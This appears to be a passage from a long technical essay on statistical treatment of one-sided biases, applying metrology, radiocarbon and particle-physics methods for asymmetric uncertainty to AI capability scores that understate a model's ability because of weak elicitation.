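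Choosing these distributions was less arbitrary than guessing σ, because other studies had measured what each parameter described. For example, a random sample in Iceland gave rates of cough and fever in the general population. The evidence sometimes conflicted. At their average values, the distributions for untested people imply that about 84 percent of those infected had mild symptoms or none, while published studies of people who tested positive suggested around 42 percent. Wu and colleagues combined the two sources into one joint distribution, so that they could use evidence about this percentage to correct the bias parameters that imply it.

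The paper also repeats the analysis under seven alternative sets of assumptions. Six gave similar results. The seventh assumed that untested people with mild or no symptoms would test positive at, on average, 25 percent of the rate among tested people, rather than 15 percent, and this increased the estimated number of infections. The estimate was therefore most sensitive to this percentage, on which, according to the paper, only one study had data from a population sample.

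A test of an AI model has fewer parts of this kind. An evaluator could try to break the shortfall down into effects of the prompt, the tools and the budget, and look for studies of each. A reader could then dispute one part without rejecting the whole, which is difficult with a single σ.

The assumption that the error has only one sign needs its own evidence. *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases* assumed that medical records could miss stress but never report it falsely, because a doctor assigns the diagnosis under defined criteria. The study gave the sensitivity of the records a distribution between 75 and 95 percent and drew 20,000 samples. The use of defined diagnostic criteria supports the assumed sign of the error, but it isn't evidence for the 75 to 95 percent range.

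### Learning the scale from better measurements

The third source of a bias distribution is a set of past cases that were later measured more accurately. In a hierarchical model, each case has its own shortfall, drawn from a common distribution whose scale is estimated from the data.

Suppose an evaluator has five earlier tests whose shortfalls later became known, with a root mean square of 6 points. That is the natural estimate of σ for a half-normal, but five cases leave σ quite uncertain. Averaging over this uncertainty, with a standard prior proportional to 1/σ, replaces the half-normal with the positive half of a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has a heavier tail. For the reading of 50, this raises the upper limit from 63.1 to 66.4 and the exceedance probability from 13.6 to 19 percent.

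Archaeologists use a version of this model. Charcoal comes from wood that may have been old when it burned, so a radiocarbon date on charcoal tends to be older than the fire. In *Dealing with Outliers and Offsets in Radiocarbon Dating*, Bronk Ramsey (2009) gives the offset an exponential distribution whose scale could be anything from 1 to 1,000 years, with equal probability for each factor of ten. In a made-up example, an occupation site has both charcoal dates and bone dates, which don't have this problem. Comparing the two narrows the scale to between 10 and 100 years. The charcoal dates then improve the estimate of when people lived there, even though they are all biased. An evaluator with many scores that took little effort to elicit could use a few well-elicited ones in the same way as the bone dates.

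*Bayesian Modeling of Wood-Age Offsets in Cremated Bone* (Rose, Meadows and Henriksen, 2020) tested whether the charcoal model could be reused for cremated bone, which absorbs carbon from the wood of the pyre. The paper compared dates on bone with dates on plant remains from the same graves. The offsets looked roughly exponential, but the charcoal model slightly underestimated them. Rose and colleagues proposed a version with a minimum offset above zero, because both the wood and the unburned bone already had some age. A half-normal shortfall would also need a minimum above zero if every routine test loses at least a few points.

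Assuming that the error always has the same sign can also be too strict. *The earliest evidence of high-elevation ice age occupation in Australia* used a modified charcoal model that allows a few samples to be too young, because charcoal can move between layers of soil.

When every case is biased, the size of the bias has to be estimated from outside the data. Stoner, Economou and Drummond (2018), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data*, estimated true tuberculosis cases in 557 regions of Brazil, none of which had complete counts. They relied on World Health Organization estimates that the country detected 91, 84 and 87 percent of cases in three successive years. Taken at face value, these estimates implied an average reporting rate of about 77 to 94 percent. Simulations showed that intervals became unreliable if such a narrow prior was even moderately off-centre,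 so Stoner and colleagues widened it to about 70 to 96 percent. In further simulations, adding some fully reported counts reduced the uncertainty more than tightening the prior did. If the same holds for AI tests, an evaluator with a limited budget should spend some of it on eliciting a few results thoroughly rather than on refining the prior for σ.

A hierarchical model assumes that the new case resembles the old ones. For AI tests, this assumption could make the estimated shortfall too large or too small. People may retest mainly the models whose first scores looked suspiciously low, which would make past shortfalls larger than typical. But a better prompt written later still doesn't elicit the model's full capability, so the improvement understates the original shortfall, and a σ fitted to such improvements will be too small.

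## Whether the stated 95 percent holds

The tested model has one particular shortfall, B, however the evaluators arrive at σ. Suppose they rerun the test many times, with fresh questions but the same clumsy prompt, and build an interval from each reading in the same way. Only the random error varies between runs. The share of these intervals that contain θ is the long-run coverage for that shortfall, and it can be very far from 95 percent.

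### Coverage at a fixed shortfall

With a flat prior on θ, the equal-tailed interval always extends a = 3.4 points below the reading and c = 15.0 points above it. It contains the true value whenever θ − x is between −a and c. Since θ − x = B − E, where E is the random error, the long-run coverage for a fixed B is

Φ((B + a)/u) − Φ((B − c)/u)

For a shortfall of 12 points, this is Φ(15.4/3) − Φ(−3.0/3), or 84 percent. The same formula works for the other intervals, with their own arms in place of a and c. The table keeps u at 3 and includes the ordinary interval, which ignores the shortfall. The second column gives the probability of an even larger shortfall under the half-normal with σ = 6.

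| Actual shortfall | Chance of a larger one | Equal-tailed, 46.6 to 65.0 | Widened, 50 ± 13.1 | Corrected, 54.8 ± 9.2 | Random error only, 50 ± 5.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 87% | 100% | 93% | 95% |
| 6 | 32% | 99.8% | 99% | 99.6% | 48% |
| 12 | 4.6% | 84% | 65% | 75% | 2% |
| 15 | 1.2% | 50% | 27% | 37% | 0.1% |
| 18 | 0.3% | 16% | 5% | 9% | under 0.01% |

The equal-tailed interval is centred 5.8 points above the reading, and its coverage depends on how far the actual shortfall is from that value. If the shortfall is 5.8, the interval misses only when random error exceeds 9.2 points, about three standard uncertainties. Coverage is at least 95 percent for shortfalls between 1.6 and 10.1 points. Above that range it falls quickly, and when the shortfall equals the upper arm of 15.0, the interval misses whenever random error lowers the reading, which happens in half of all runs.

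When the shortfall is large, the true value is above the interval in practically every miss. The widened interval has the lowest coverage there of the three intervals that allow for a shortfall, because so much of its length is below the reading. Its near-perfect coverage at zero shortfall doesn't help someone who is worried that the model is better than it looks.

The 87 percent at zero is a different kind of failure, in which θ lies below the whole interval. With perfect elicitation, this happens whenever luck raises the reading by more than 3.4 points. Evaluators who wrote an excellent prompt but assumed σ = 6 will overstate the model's ability more often than they would expect from the stated 95 percent. The shortest interval has a longer lower arm and covers 90 percent in this case.

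Adding questions only partly fixes this. With four times as many (about 1,110), u falls to 1.5 and the interval shrinks slightly. Coverage rises from 84 to 89 percent for a shortfall of 12, but it falls from 87 to 78 percent at zero and from 50 to 22 percent at 15. With unlimited questions, the equal-tailed interval extends from 0.2 to 13.4 points above the reading, so it always contains the true value if the shortfall is within that range and never does otherwise, including for a perfectly elicited model, whose shortfall is zero.

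### The average that does hold

The 95 percent is correct as an average over the assumed shortfalls. If B varies from test to test according to the half-normal with σ = 6, then B − E has the distribution used to construct the interval, and 95 percent of the tests give an interval containing θ. The true scores can have any distribution, because θ does not appear in the coverage formula. About 70 percent of the tests would have a shortfall between 1.6 and 10.1 points, where coverage is above 95 percent. This offsets the lower coverage in the 21 percent with smaller shortfalls and the 9 percent with larger ones.

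This is a case of a general theorem that Heinrich, Blocker and colleagues (2004) prove in *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach*. Under this theorem, the coverage of a Bayesian interval, averaged over the prior, equals the stated probability. Heinrich and colleagues study particle counts, using a flat prior for signal strength that extends to infinity. Very strong signals therefore dominate the average, but physicists care mostly about weak ones, so they call the result academic rather than practical. They also warn that in some problems a 95 percent Bayesian interval can have zero coverage at particular values, as the equal-tailed interval does when the model is perfectly elicited and the number of questions is unlimited. The average is more meaningful for the shortfall because the half-normal prior puts most of its weight on sizes an evaluator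 might meet.

Coverage also depends on σ, and underestimating σ is more damaging than overestimating it. Suppose a laboratory uses σ = 6 for every model, but the shortfalls of the models it tests follow a half-normal distribution with a different scale. If the true scale is 9, average coverage drops to 87 percent, and if it is 12, to 76 percent. If it is 3, average coverage is still 95 percent, but the interval is nearly five points longer than it needs to be.

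Gustafson and Greenland (2009), in *Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data*, call this average "labwise coverage", the proportion of right answers a research team reports over a long series of studies of different things. In their first case, where the data do reveal the quantity of interest, a wrong prior does little harm. Across seven deliberately wrong priors, the coverage of nominal 95 percent intervals stayed between 90 and 97 percent.

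Gustafson and Greenland then considered a survey in which some people did not respond and the data could not show how they differed from those who did. Each simulated survey approached 500 people, of whom about a third typically did not respond. The unknown bias parameter was the difference in log-odds of having the condition between nonrespondents and respondents. Assuming this difference was between −2 and 2, they compared a Bayesian interval that treated all values in the range as equally probable with an interval that used only the bounds. They also included the naive interval, which assumes no difference. They simulated 10,000 surveys for each set of true parameter values.

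| Actual difference | Naive | Bounds only | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from −2 to 2, as assumed | 42% | 99% | 95% |
| Anywhere from −3 to 3 | 30% | 93% | 80% |
| Always 2 | 9% | 95% | 71% |
| Average length of interval | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

The Bayesian interval has its stated 95 percent coverage when the bias follows the prior, but coverage falls to 71 percent when the bias stays at the edge of the assumed range. For nominal 80 percent intervals, coverage there falls to 31 percent. The bounds-only interval keeps its stated coverage at the edge but is 17 percent longer on average. The bounded interval for the test score, 45.1 to 66.9, likewise has at least 95 percent coverage for every shortfall up to its cap of 12, but only 74 percent for a shortfall of 15.

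Gustafson and Greenland do not choose between the two, but they argue that Bayesian intervals should appeal even to people who judge a method by its long-run success, because investigators can simulate how coverage changes as reality departs from the prior. An evaluator can run the same kind of simulation for a test score in a few minutes. It shows which shortfalls would push coverage below 95 percent, but not whether the model has one of them.

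### Which repetitions should count

Metrologists have argued for years about whether coverage intervals should have to meet a long-run success criterion. According to *On the meaning of coverage probabilities* (2009), Willink, Hall, and Possolo and colleagues had argued that the stated probability should roughly equal the proportion of independent intervals, over time, that contain the true value. Lira had replied that it can only be a degree of belief that the quoted interval contains the true value. The paper gives two examples to support Lira's view. An earlier paper, *On the long-run success rate of coverage intervals* (2008), accepts that the long-run criterion seems reasonable and examines it using a specific example.

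JCGM's official definition leans towards treating the stated probability as a degree of belief, since it describes that probability as "based on the information available". *An extension to GUM methodology* (2013) objects that the supplements to the GUM thereby abandon success rate as the goal of uncertainty analysis and replace it with an unspecified idea of achievement.

This is a fair complaint, but successes can also be counted without fixing the true value. *Interval estimations in metrology* (Mana and Palmisano, 2014) studies a quantity that must be positive, measured with normal random error of standard deviation u. Willink had simulated repeated measurements of one such quantity and found that Bayesian intervals did not contain the true value at the stated rate. In Mana and Palmisano's version, which uses 68 percent intervals, the discrepancy appears when the quantity is smaller than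 about u.

They resolve the paradox by fixing the reading instead. Their simulation starts from some true value, draws a random reading for it, and shifts both by the same amount so that the reading equals the observed one. It discards any shifted true value that is negative and counts how many of the rest are inside the single interval for that reading. The success rate is then 68 percent, as stated. For the test score, the equivalent is a large collection of models that all scored 50 but have very different true scores and shortfalls. If the assumptions are right, 95 percent of them have a true score between 46.6 and 65.0.

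Mana and Palmisano also show that an interval can have exact long-run coverage and still not be sensible. The classical interval, x ± u, contains the true value in 68 percent of repetitions, whatever that value is. But if a reading is below −u, the whole interval is negative, so it has no chance of containing a quantity known to be positive. Discarding such intervals and measuring again raises the coverage above 68 percent by an amount that depends on the unknown true value.

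For a positive quantity, the problem arises only at values close to zero, and a more precise instrument shrinks the range of values affected. For a test score with a hidden shortfall, however, adding questions shrinks that range only up to a point. Even with unlimited questions, the interval never contains the true value if the shortfall is below 0.2 or above 13.4 points.

A similar question arises in particle physics, where a detector's efficiency is also a fixed but imperfectly known number. According to *Coverage Of Confidence Intervals For Poisson Statistics In Presence Of Systematic Uncertainties*, it is generally accepted that such numbers should vary from one simulated experiment to the next. The paper also finds that coverage calculated this way differs from coverage calculated with the numbers held fixed.

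Varying the shortfall is the natural choice for a laboratory that tests hundreds of models, because those models have many different shortfalls. The resulting coverage is less reassuring to someone deciding about one model, who would prefer the coverage for that model's actual shortfall. But looking that up requires knowing the shortfall, and anyone who knew it would not need the interval. The fixed-shortfall table is still worth consulting because it shows that the interval nearly always ends too low for a small group of models, which cannot be seen from the 95 percent figure alone.

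### What Supplement 1 can promise

Possolo, one of those who had asked for long-run success in 2009, later co-wrote a review of the subject for NIST's research journal. In that review, *Coverage Intervals*, Stoudt, Pintar and Possolo (2021) conclude that much of the criticism of Monte Carlo intervals comes from expecting too much of them.

Stoudt and colleagues interpret a Supplement 1 interval as a prediction interval for the next value drawn from the output distribution. Their explanation starts with seven draws from any continuous distribution. Sorted by size, the draws divide the number line into eight slots, including the two open ends. Before any of the draws, an eighth draw has a one in eight chance of landing in each slot, so an interval made of seven neighbouring slots has an 87.5 percent probability of containing it. A Supplement 1 interval works the same way with about a million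 draws. It covers a stated share of the output distribution, not a particular feature such as the mean or the median.

In special cases, however, a Supplement 1 interval also has the long-run coverage that classical statisticians want. The review includes 16 measurements of the iron content of an ore powder, which look like a sample from a normal distribution. The Supplement 1 interval for the average content is 66.85 to 67.35 percent, identical to the classical confidence interval, so it has the same coverage. The agreement depends on having repeated measurements of the quantity itself, and no such measurements exist for a shortfall.

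At the other extreme, Stoudt and colleagues construct a distribution whose mean is never inside the interval, and name it after Nemesis, the Greek goddess who punishes arrogance. For a requested coverage of 75 percent, it has three possible values:

- 1/9, with probability 9/27
- 1/3, with probability 17/27
- 27, with probability 1/27

The rare large value raises the mean to about 1.25. But 96 percent of the probability is at 1/3 or below, so with a large sample the equal-tailed interval runs from 1/9 to 1/3 and excludes the mean. More draws from the distribution do not help, and for any other requested coverage, some distribution causes the same failure.

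The half-normal shortfall is far too mild for this, and its mean is well inside the interval. A rare but very large shortfall would cause a related problem. Suppose the evaluators assign a 2 percent probability to a shortfall of exactly 30 points (perhaps the prompt triggers refusals that they mistake for failures) and the rest to the half-normal with σ = 6. The upper end of the equal-tailed interval rises from 65.0 to 68.8. It would still be 68.8 if the rare shortfall were 45 points instead of 30, so the interval reflects the probability of the rare shortfall but not its size.

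On the review's interpretation, the 95 percent for the test score means only that if someone draws a shortfall and a random error from the assumed distributions and combines them with the reading of 50, the result will be between 46.6 and 65.0 about 95 percent of the time. This is true by construction, and the same would hold for an interval based on an absurd σ. Applying the claim to real models requires evidence that their shortfalls resemble the assumed ones.

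### When someone has measured the bias

Published comparisons of rules for handling bias look more reassuring because they concern a bias that somebody has estimated. Phillips and colleagues calculated the confidence that three rules achieve as the bias grows, assuming normal distributions. The standard uncertainty u includes the uncertainty of the bias estimate. The table uses a coverage factor of 2, so the target is 95.4 percent. The last column shows how much of a manufacturing specification zone the interval uses up in a typical case where an interval around a corrected reading would take 25 percent. This matters because a factory can accept a part only if the reading is inside the specification by a margin that allows for uncertainty. The confidence figures for a bias of 4u follow from the formulas of Phillips and colleagues.

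| Rule for an uncorrected bias | Confidence at bias 2u | Confidence at bias 4u | Share of specification zone at 4u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in quadrature with the expanded uncertainty | under 80% | 68% | 56% |
| Bias in quadrature with the standard uncertainty | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | over 100% |
| Asymmetric arms, none below zero | 95.4% | 97.7% | 37.5% |

The rule in the top row fails because it leaves too little room for random error when the bias is large. At a bias of 2u, the half-width is √(4 + 4)u = 2.83u, which leaves only 0.83u beyond the bias for random error. As the bias grows further, that margin shrinks towards zero and the confidence falls towards 50 percent. The rule in the second row is safe, but at a bias of 4u it leaves a manufacturer with no acceptable parts. The asymmetric interval's confidence stays at exactly 95.4 percent until the bias exceeds 2u, after which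 the interval is slightly longer than necessary because its arms are not allowed to be negative. It is also the shortest of the three at every bias.

O'Donnell and Hibbert (2005), in *Treatment of bias in estimating measurement uncertainty*, used simulation to compare a larger set of strategies: all sensible combinations of correcting for a bias or enlarging the uncertainty, including strategies that act only when the bias is statistically significant. They used Latin hypercube sampling, a form of Monte Carlo that spreads its draws evenly over each input distribution, with 125,000 iterations for a range of bias values. They scored each strategy by the fraction of results whose interval contained the true value.

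Estimating the bias and always correcting for it worked best across the whole range. Adding the absolute bias to the expanded uncertainty was the best way to enlarge the uncertainty when the bias is significant. This is the linear rule that gave 36.0 to 64.0 for the test score. In a later exchange, O'Donnell and Hibbert (2007) defended the approach in *Do we really need to account for run bias ...* as giving a realistic uncertainty rather than a "safe" one.

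Neither comparison tests an assumed bias, and coverage depends heavily on whether the bias is assumed or measured. Suppose the evaluators could measure each model's shortfall with an unbiased error whose standard deviation is 3.62 points. They would add the measured value to the reading and report ± 9.2 points, as in the corrected interval. If the shortfall is 18, the measured value is around 18, and adding it cancels the shortfall. Only the random error of the two measurements remains, with a standard deviation of √(3.0² + 3.62²) = 4.70, so coverage is 95 percent whatever the shortfall.

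Evaluators who assume a mean shortfall of 4.79 add 4.79 every time. Their interval has exactly the same length, but it covers the true value 93 percent of the time when the shortfall is zero and 9 percent when it is 18. The standard deviation of 3.62 describes an error that varies between repetitions in one case and a belief about a constant in the other. Cox and O'Hagan objected to mixing these two kinds of standard deviation, and here the mixing visibly affects coverage.

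O'Donnell and Hibbert's result therefore supports correcting for a bias the laboratory has measured, but not adding a guessed 4.8 points to a test score. A simulation could not justify the guess, because its result would depend on the shortfalls the programmer chose. Phillips and colleagues could measure the bias in their length example because they had a reference standard with a calibrated length. The equivalent for AI would be a model whose score under full elicitation is already known.

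## Combining several one-sided effects

A reading can be too low for several reasons at once, such as a poor prompt and a small budget. If every effect has its own non-negative shortfall, the total is B = B₁ + B₂ + … + Bₙ, and its distribution follows from three rules:

- The means add, whether or not the effects are related.
- The variances add if the effects are independent.
- The third central moments, E[(B − E(B))³], also add if the effects are independent. Skewness is this moment divided by the cube of the standard deviation, so n identical effects have a total skewness of one effect's skewness divided by √n.

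### Four shortfalls of three points

Suppose four independent shortfalls each have a half-normal distribution with σ = 3 points. Each has a mean of 2.39, a variance of 3.27 and a skewness of 0.995. The total has a mean of 9.6 points, a variance of 13.1, a standard deviation of 3.6 and a skewness of 0.50.

Adding the upper errors in quadrature gives an interval that is too low. A half-normal variable is below σ with 68 percent probability, so an evaluator might write each of the four effects as +3/−0, by analogy with the usual one-standard-deviation error. Quadrature then gives √(4 × 3²) = 6, or +6/−0. But the mean total is 9.6, and the range from 0 to 6 contains only 16 percent of the probability, not 68.

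Quadrature suits errors centred on zero because positive and negative errors partly cancel, but shortfalls are never negative, so they can't cancel. The shortcut in effect replaces the four shortfalls with the single half-normal of the running example (σ = 6), which has the same variance as their sum but half the mean.

The same arithmetic can mislead an evaluator who splits up an overall judgement. If σ = 6 describes the whole shortfall, replacing it with four parts of σ = 3 doubles the expected shortfall without any new evidence. Four parts of σ = 1.5 keep the mean at 4.8 but halve the standard deviation to 1.8.

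### When the effects share a cause

Four shortfalls in the same test may not be independent. A hurried team might write a bad prompt, provide too few tools and set too small a budget. In the extreme case, a single cause makes all four shortfalls always equal. The total is then four times one shortfall and has a half-normal distribution with σ = 12. Its mean is still 9.6, but its standard deviation doubles to 7.2 and its skewness returns to 0.995. Between independence and this extreme, the variance is 13.1 × (1 + 3ρ), where ρ is the correlation between each pair. A correlation of 0.5 gives a standard deviation of 5.7.

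The table applies these totals to the reading of 50, with u = 3 and a flat prior on θ.

| Assumed total shortfall | Mean | Standard deviation | 95th percentile | θ above 60 | θ above 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent effects, σ = 3 | 9.6 | 3.6 | 16.0 | 45% | 2% |
| Four fully dependent effects, σ = 3 | 9.6 | 7.2 | 23.5 | 42% | 11% |
| Quadrature shortcut, σ = 6 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 11.8 | 14% | 0.3% |

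Dependence barely changes the probability that the true value exceeds 60, because the expected true value is 59.6 whether the effects are independent or fully dependent, but it makes a true value above 70 almost six times as likely. The equal-tailed 95 percent interval is 50.9 to 69.3 for independent effects and 47.7 to 77.7 for fully dependent ones. The interval for independent effects excludes the reading because four unrelated shortfalls are unlikely to all be close to zero.

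Adding the effects also assumes that they do not overlap. If a model already fails a question because of a bad prompt, a short time limit cannot lower its score on that question any further, so the total effect may be smaller than the sum. It may also be larger, for example if a tool helps only when the prompt explains how to use it.

An evaluator who states only bounds for each effect has to add the upper bounds, so four shortfalls of at most 6 points each give a total between 0 and 24 points. If the evaluator treats the shortfalls as independent and uniform, 95 percent of the probability lies between 5.3 and 18.7 points, because all four are unlikely to be near the same end of their ranges. This narrower range depends on the assumption of independence.

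### D'Agostini's objection to unequal errors

Particle physicists often have to combine results whose upper and lower errors are unequal. The ATLAS experiment at CERN, for example, has published a Higgs boson width of 4.5 +3.3/−2.5 MeV. To combine such numbers, physicists commonly add the central values, then add the upper errors in quadrature and, separately, the lower errors in quadrature.

D'Agostini shows how inaccurate the usual method can be, using a triangular distribution that runs from −1 to 1 and peaks at 0.5. Reporting the peak with a 68 percent interval gives 0.50 +0.22/−0.66. The usual method adds the peaks and combines the errors in quadrature, which gives 1.00 +0.31/−0.93 for the sum of two such quantities. The actual sum has a mean of 0.34 and peaks at 0.45, lower than the peak of either quantity alone. For ten quantities, the usual method gives 5.00 +0.69/−2.07, while the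 correct result is 1.70 ± 1.32. Each peak is 0.33 above the mean, so the total difference grows in proportion to the number of quantities, n, while the errors grow only as √n.

D'Agostini therefore wants every result to include its mean and standard deviation, and to describe the shape of the distribution if it is skewed. In the example, the mean of 0.17 and standard deviation of 0.42 would have been enough to get the sum right. The shifts partly cancel when skews point in different directions, so shortfalls, which all have the same sign, are the worst case.

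D'Agostini offers approximate conversions for readers who have only the published errors. If the asymmetry comes from a systematic effect that influences the result nonlinearly, the reader shifts the central value by half the difference between the upper and lower errors and uses their average as the standard deviation. For asymmetric statistical errors, the shift is roughly the whole difference. Applied to a made-up result of 6.0 with errors of +1.0/−2.0 and +0.3/−0.9, these rules give 4.69 ± 1.62. The distributions behind the example have a mean of 4.54 and a standard deviation of 1.61. D'Agostini admits that this close agreement was lucky, because one correction was too large and the other too small.

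### Distributions and likelihoods

Barlow, Brazzale and Volobouev (preprint 2024, journal publication 2026) agree that the usual method is wrong. If n identical effects have errors of +a and −b, the method gives +a√n and −b√n, which are just as lopsided as the original errors. But by the central limit theorem, the distribution of the sum should become more symmetric as n grows.

Their paper distinguishes the spread of a probability distribution from an interval read from a likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data as a function of the unknown true value. Physicists write both in the same notation. The two agree for a normal distribution, but for a skewed one their longer arms can be on opposite sides. Suppose an instrument reads too low half the time, by amounts that follow a half-normal with σ = 1, and too high half the time, with σ = 5. If it reads 11.7, the spread of the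 instrument is +5.0/−1.0, but the interval for the true value is +1.0/−5.0, because a reading that is far off is probably too high. If the error instead makes readings fall short, the interval for the true value has its longer arm above the reading.

To combine distributions, Barlow, Brazzale and Volobouev add the means, variances and third moments, then find a curve that has those totals. One of their curves is the "dimidiated" Gaussian, made of two half-normals with different widths but equal probability. For the four independent shortfalls, it gives a median of 9.0 points and a central 68 percent range of 6.1 to 13.3, close to the exact 5.9 to 13.2. The three recommend trying at least two kinds of curve, because results differ when the asymmetry is large. For example, combining two errors of +1.5/−0.5 gives +1.93/−0.97 with a central value shift of 0.41 using the dimidiated curve, and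 +2.07/−1.12 with a shift of 0.53 using a parabolic one.

Monte Carlo sampling requires choosing a curve for each input but not for the total. *Near-Threshold Dynamics of χc1(3872) and T+cc(3875) States via Effective Range Expansion* (2026) draws 50,000 values, using a different standard deviation on each side of the published value where the errors are unequal, and takes the final errors from the resulting percentiles.

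Likelihoods have no mean or variance, so they need different treatment. Barlow, Brazzale and Volobouev combine several measurements of one quantity by approximating each likelihood from its published errors and multiplying the likelihoods together. In their example, two experiments each measure three particle lifetimes. Analysing all six lifetimes together gives an average of 1.13 +0.62/−0.36. Their method gives the same figures from just the two published results, whereas separate quadrature gives errors of +0.73/−0.33. They provide software for both kinds of calculation in R and in Python and C++. The procedures assume independent errors, so they don't cover four shortfalls with a common cause.

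Likelihoods can also combine one-sided limits differently from distributions. A physicist can remove an unwanted unknown by "profiling" it, which means setting it to the value that best fits the data. *Agentic Re-Casting using Agentic Re-Simulations* (2026) notes that flat theoretical uncertainties then add linearly, while Gaussian ones add in quadrature. Four flat shortfalls of up to 6 points each would allow any total up to 24 points equally well, as in the calculation with bounds alone.

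### Where the two sides differ

The dispute is partly about the meaning of probability. D'Agostini is a Bayesian and mocks attempts to handle systematic effects without assigning probabilities to unknown constants. Barlow opened a 2023 workshop talk by insisting on a frequentist answer first, because until then a Bayesian analysis would "just be confusing".

The difference changes the result reported for a count of five random events. Barlow, Brazzale and Volobouev report the peak of the likelihood with its interval, 5 +2.6/−1.9. With a flat prior, D'Agostini's approach gives a posterior mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2.4.

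The two sides disagree much less about a shortfall. The half-normal assumed for it is a probability distribution rather than a likelihood, and in that case both sides require shifting the central value. *Averaging Measurements with Hidden Correlations and Asymmetric Errors* also finds that asymmetric systematic errors shift the estimate, whereas asymmetric statistical errors do not.

When people refuse to shift the value, Barlow, Brazzale and Volobouev suggest averaging the two errors and reporting a symmetric one. But D'Agostini worries more about groups that do this than about those that publish unequal errors, because unequal errors at least let readers attempt a correction. Averaging is reasonable for +0.46/−0.44, but for a one-sided effect the shift is too large to ignore.

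### Variations that move the result only one way

Physicists usually estimate a systematic effect by changing one uncertain input by one standard deviation in each direction and repeating the analysis. Their software often takes both results as input. *Factorizable Normalizing Flows for parameter-dependent density morphing* (2026) describes "up" and "down" histograms that bracket the nominal one, and *Gaussian Process Eigenmodes for Statistical and Systematic Uncertainties in Template Fits* (2026) explains how the HistFactory model interpolates between them. But sometimes only one variation exists, such as a single alternative simulation.

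A common solution is to mirror the one-sided variation. *Fiducial cross-section measurements of the production of a prompt photon* (2018), an ATLAS analysis, reflects the existing variation about the nominal value to create the missing one. *Measurement of the energy asymmetry in tt̄j production at 13 TeV* (2021), also from ATLAS, uses the one-sided difference as the standard deviation of a symmetric Gaussian. Software generally lets the user choose whether to symmetrise. *HistFitter software framework for statistical data analysis* (2014) describes separate keywords for one-sided and symmetrised uncertainties, and CERN's *Small improvements to TQSystematicsHandler* adds an option to symmetrise one-sided effects.

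Mirroring a single half-normal shortfall with σ = 6 gives Krystek's widened interval of 50 ± 13.1, which has exactly 95 percent coverage. With several effects, mirroring no longer guarantees that coverage. Mirroring the four shortfalls of σ = 3 gives the same interval, but the true value now has a 22 percent chance of being above 63.1. With sixteen independent shortfalls of σ = 1.5, the interval would still be the same but would contain the true value only 10 percent of the time.

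The proof for one effect gave the whole shortfall a single random sign. Mirroring several effects separately gives each its own sign, so the calculation lets them cancel, which real shortfalls cannot do. Using the larger error on both sides has the same flaw, because it also mirrors the error, turning +3/−0 into ±3. *171Yb Reference Data* (2025), a collection of atomic measurements, uses this rule and calls it conservative. That description is fair for one asymmetric result but not for a sum of shortfalls.

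An evaluator who wants to leave the reading at 50 must add the means of the four shortfalls before squaring. The standard uncertainty from the shortfalls is √(9.6² + 3.6²) = 10.2, and including random error gives 50 ± 20.9. *e+e- → ss̄ at √s = 250 GeV at future linear colliders* (2026) combines a mean shift and a spread in this way for its own analysis procedure. Correcting the reading instead gives 59.6 ± 9.2, an interval less than half as wide.

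Sometimes an input can vary in either direction, but both variations move the result the same way, as when a measuring device tilts left or right. D'Agostini says the value should undoubtedly be shifted in such cases, and assumes that the result is a quadratic function of the input. If both variations raise the result by d, the mean shift is d and the standard deviation is d√2. For the tilted device, these formulas give the same mean and standard deviation as the GUM.

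Barlow, Brazzale and Volobouev call this a "flipped" distribution. For equal shifts, their formulas using two straight lines instead of a parabola give the mean and variance of a half-normal. They suggest replacing a flipped distribution with an ordinary dimidiated one that has the same three moments.

A third rule, from *Modelling theoretical uncertainties in phenomenological analyses for particle physics* (2016), handles unequal errors by moving the centre by half their difference and replacing both with their average. The table compares these treatments for four independent effects, each of which raises the estimate by 3 points when its input changes by one standard deviation.

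| Treatment of each effect | Total added to the reading | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror it, as ±3 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Write it as +3/−0 and shift by half the difference | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Straight-line response in both directions (half-normal) | 9.6 | 3.6 |
| Parabolic response in both directions | 12.0 | 8.5 |

Mirroring does less harm in a typical physics fit, where many small effects shift the result in different directions and the data may constrain some of them. Mirroring is hard to defend when the effects are shortfalls that all lower the score. The choice between straight lines and a parabola depends on how the result responds to the input, and two variations of the same size are not enough to determine that. For an effect that matters, Barlow, Brazzale and Volobouev advise repeating the analysis with more variations and more data.

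## How far AI capability scores fall short, and whether the error is one-sided

The half-normal scale of σ = 6 points has so far been only an illustration. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested the same AI models under weaker and stronger elicitation. Stronger elicitation usually raised scores, by a fraction of a point to 36 points, but occasionally lowered them. Other studies found scores that were too high, which the equation x = θ − B + random error does not allow for.

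### What a fully elicited score means

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the aim as evaluating models "at the upper limit of their abilities". Under that aim, θ is the highest expected score that any legitimate combination of prompt, tools and budget would produce, so B cannot be negative by definition. A measured score above θ must come from luck or from successes that should not count.

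When it models sensitivity to the wording of questions, *Position* instead defines capability as the average over all natural phrasings, and assumes that the shifts caused by phrasing average zero. Suppose ten equally natural phrasings give expected scores from 44 to 56, with an average of 50. If θ is the average, 50, a phrasing picked at random may score above or below it. If θ is the maximum, 56, every other phrasing scores below it. The sign of the error therefore depends partly on the definition. The average suits someone who wants to know what ordinary users will get from a model, and the maximum suits someone worried about a determined attacker.

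A maximum also needs a stated budget, which evaluators measure in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* argues that capability is a curve over the budget, and that a score taken while the curve is still rising is only a lower bound. In earlier work on cybersecurity tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of points. Such a curve doesn't level off before 100 percent, so θ has to be defined at a particular budget, such as "the best score at 50 million tokens per task".

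Where this pattern holds, it gives the evaluator an equation for one part of the shortfall, much as geometry does for the tilted axis:

B = g × log₂(T/t)

Here t is the budget in the test, T is the budget in the definition of θ, and g is the gain per doubling of the budget. If g is 3 points and t is an eighth of T, this part of the shortfall is 9 points.

### Larger token budgets

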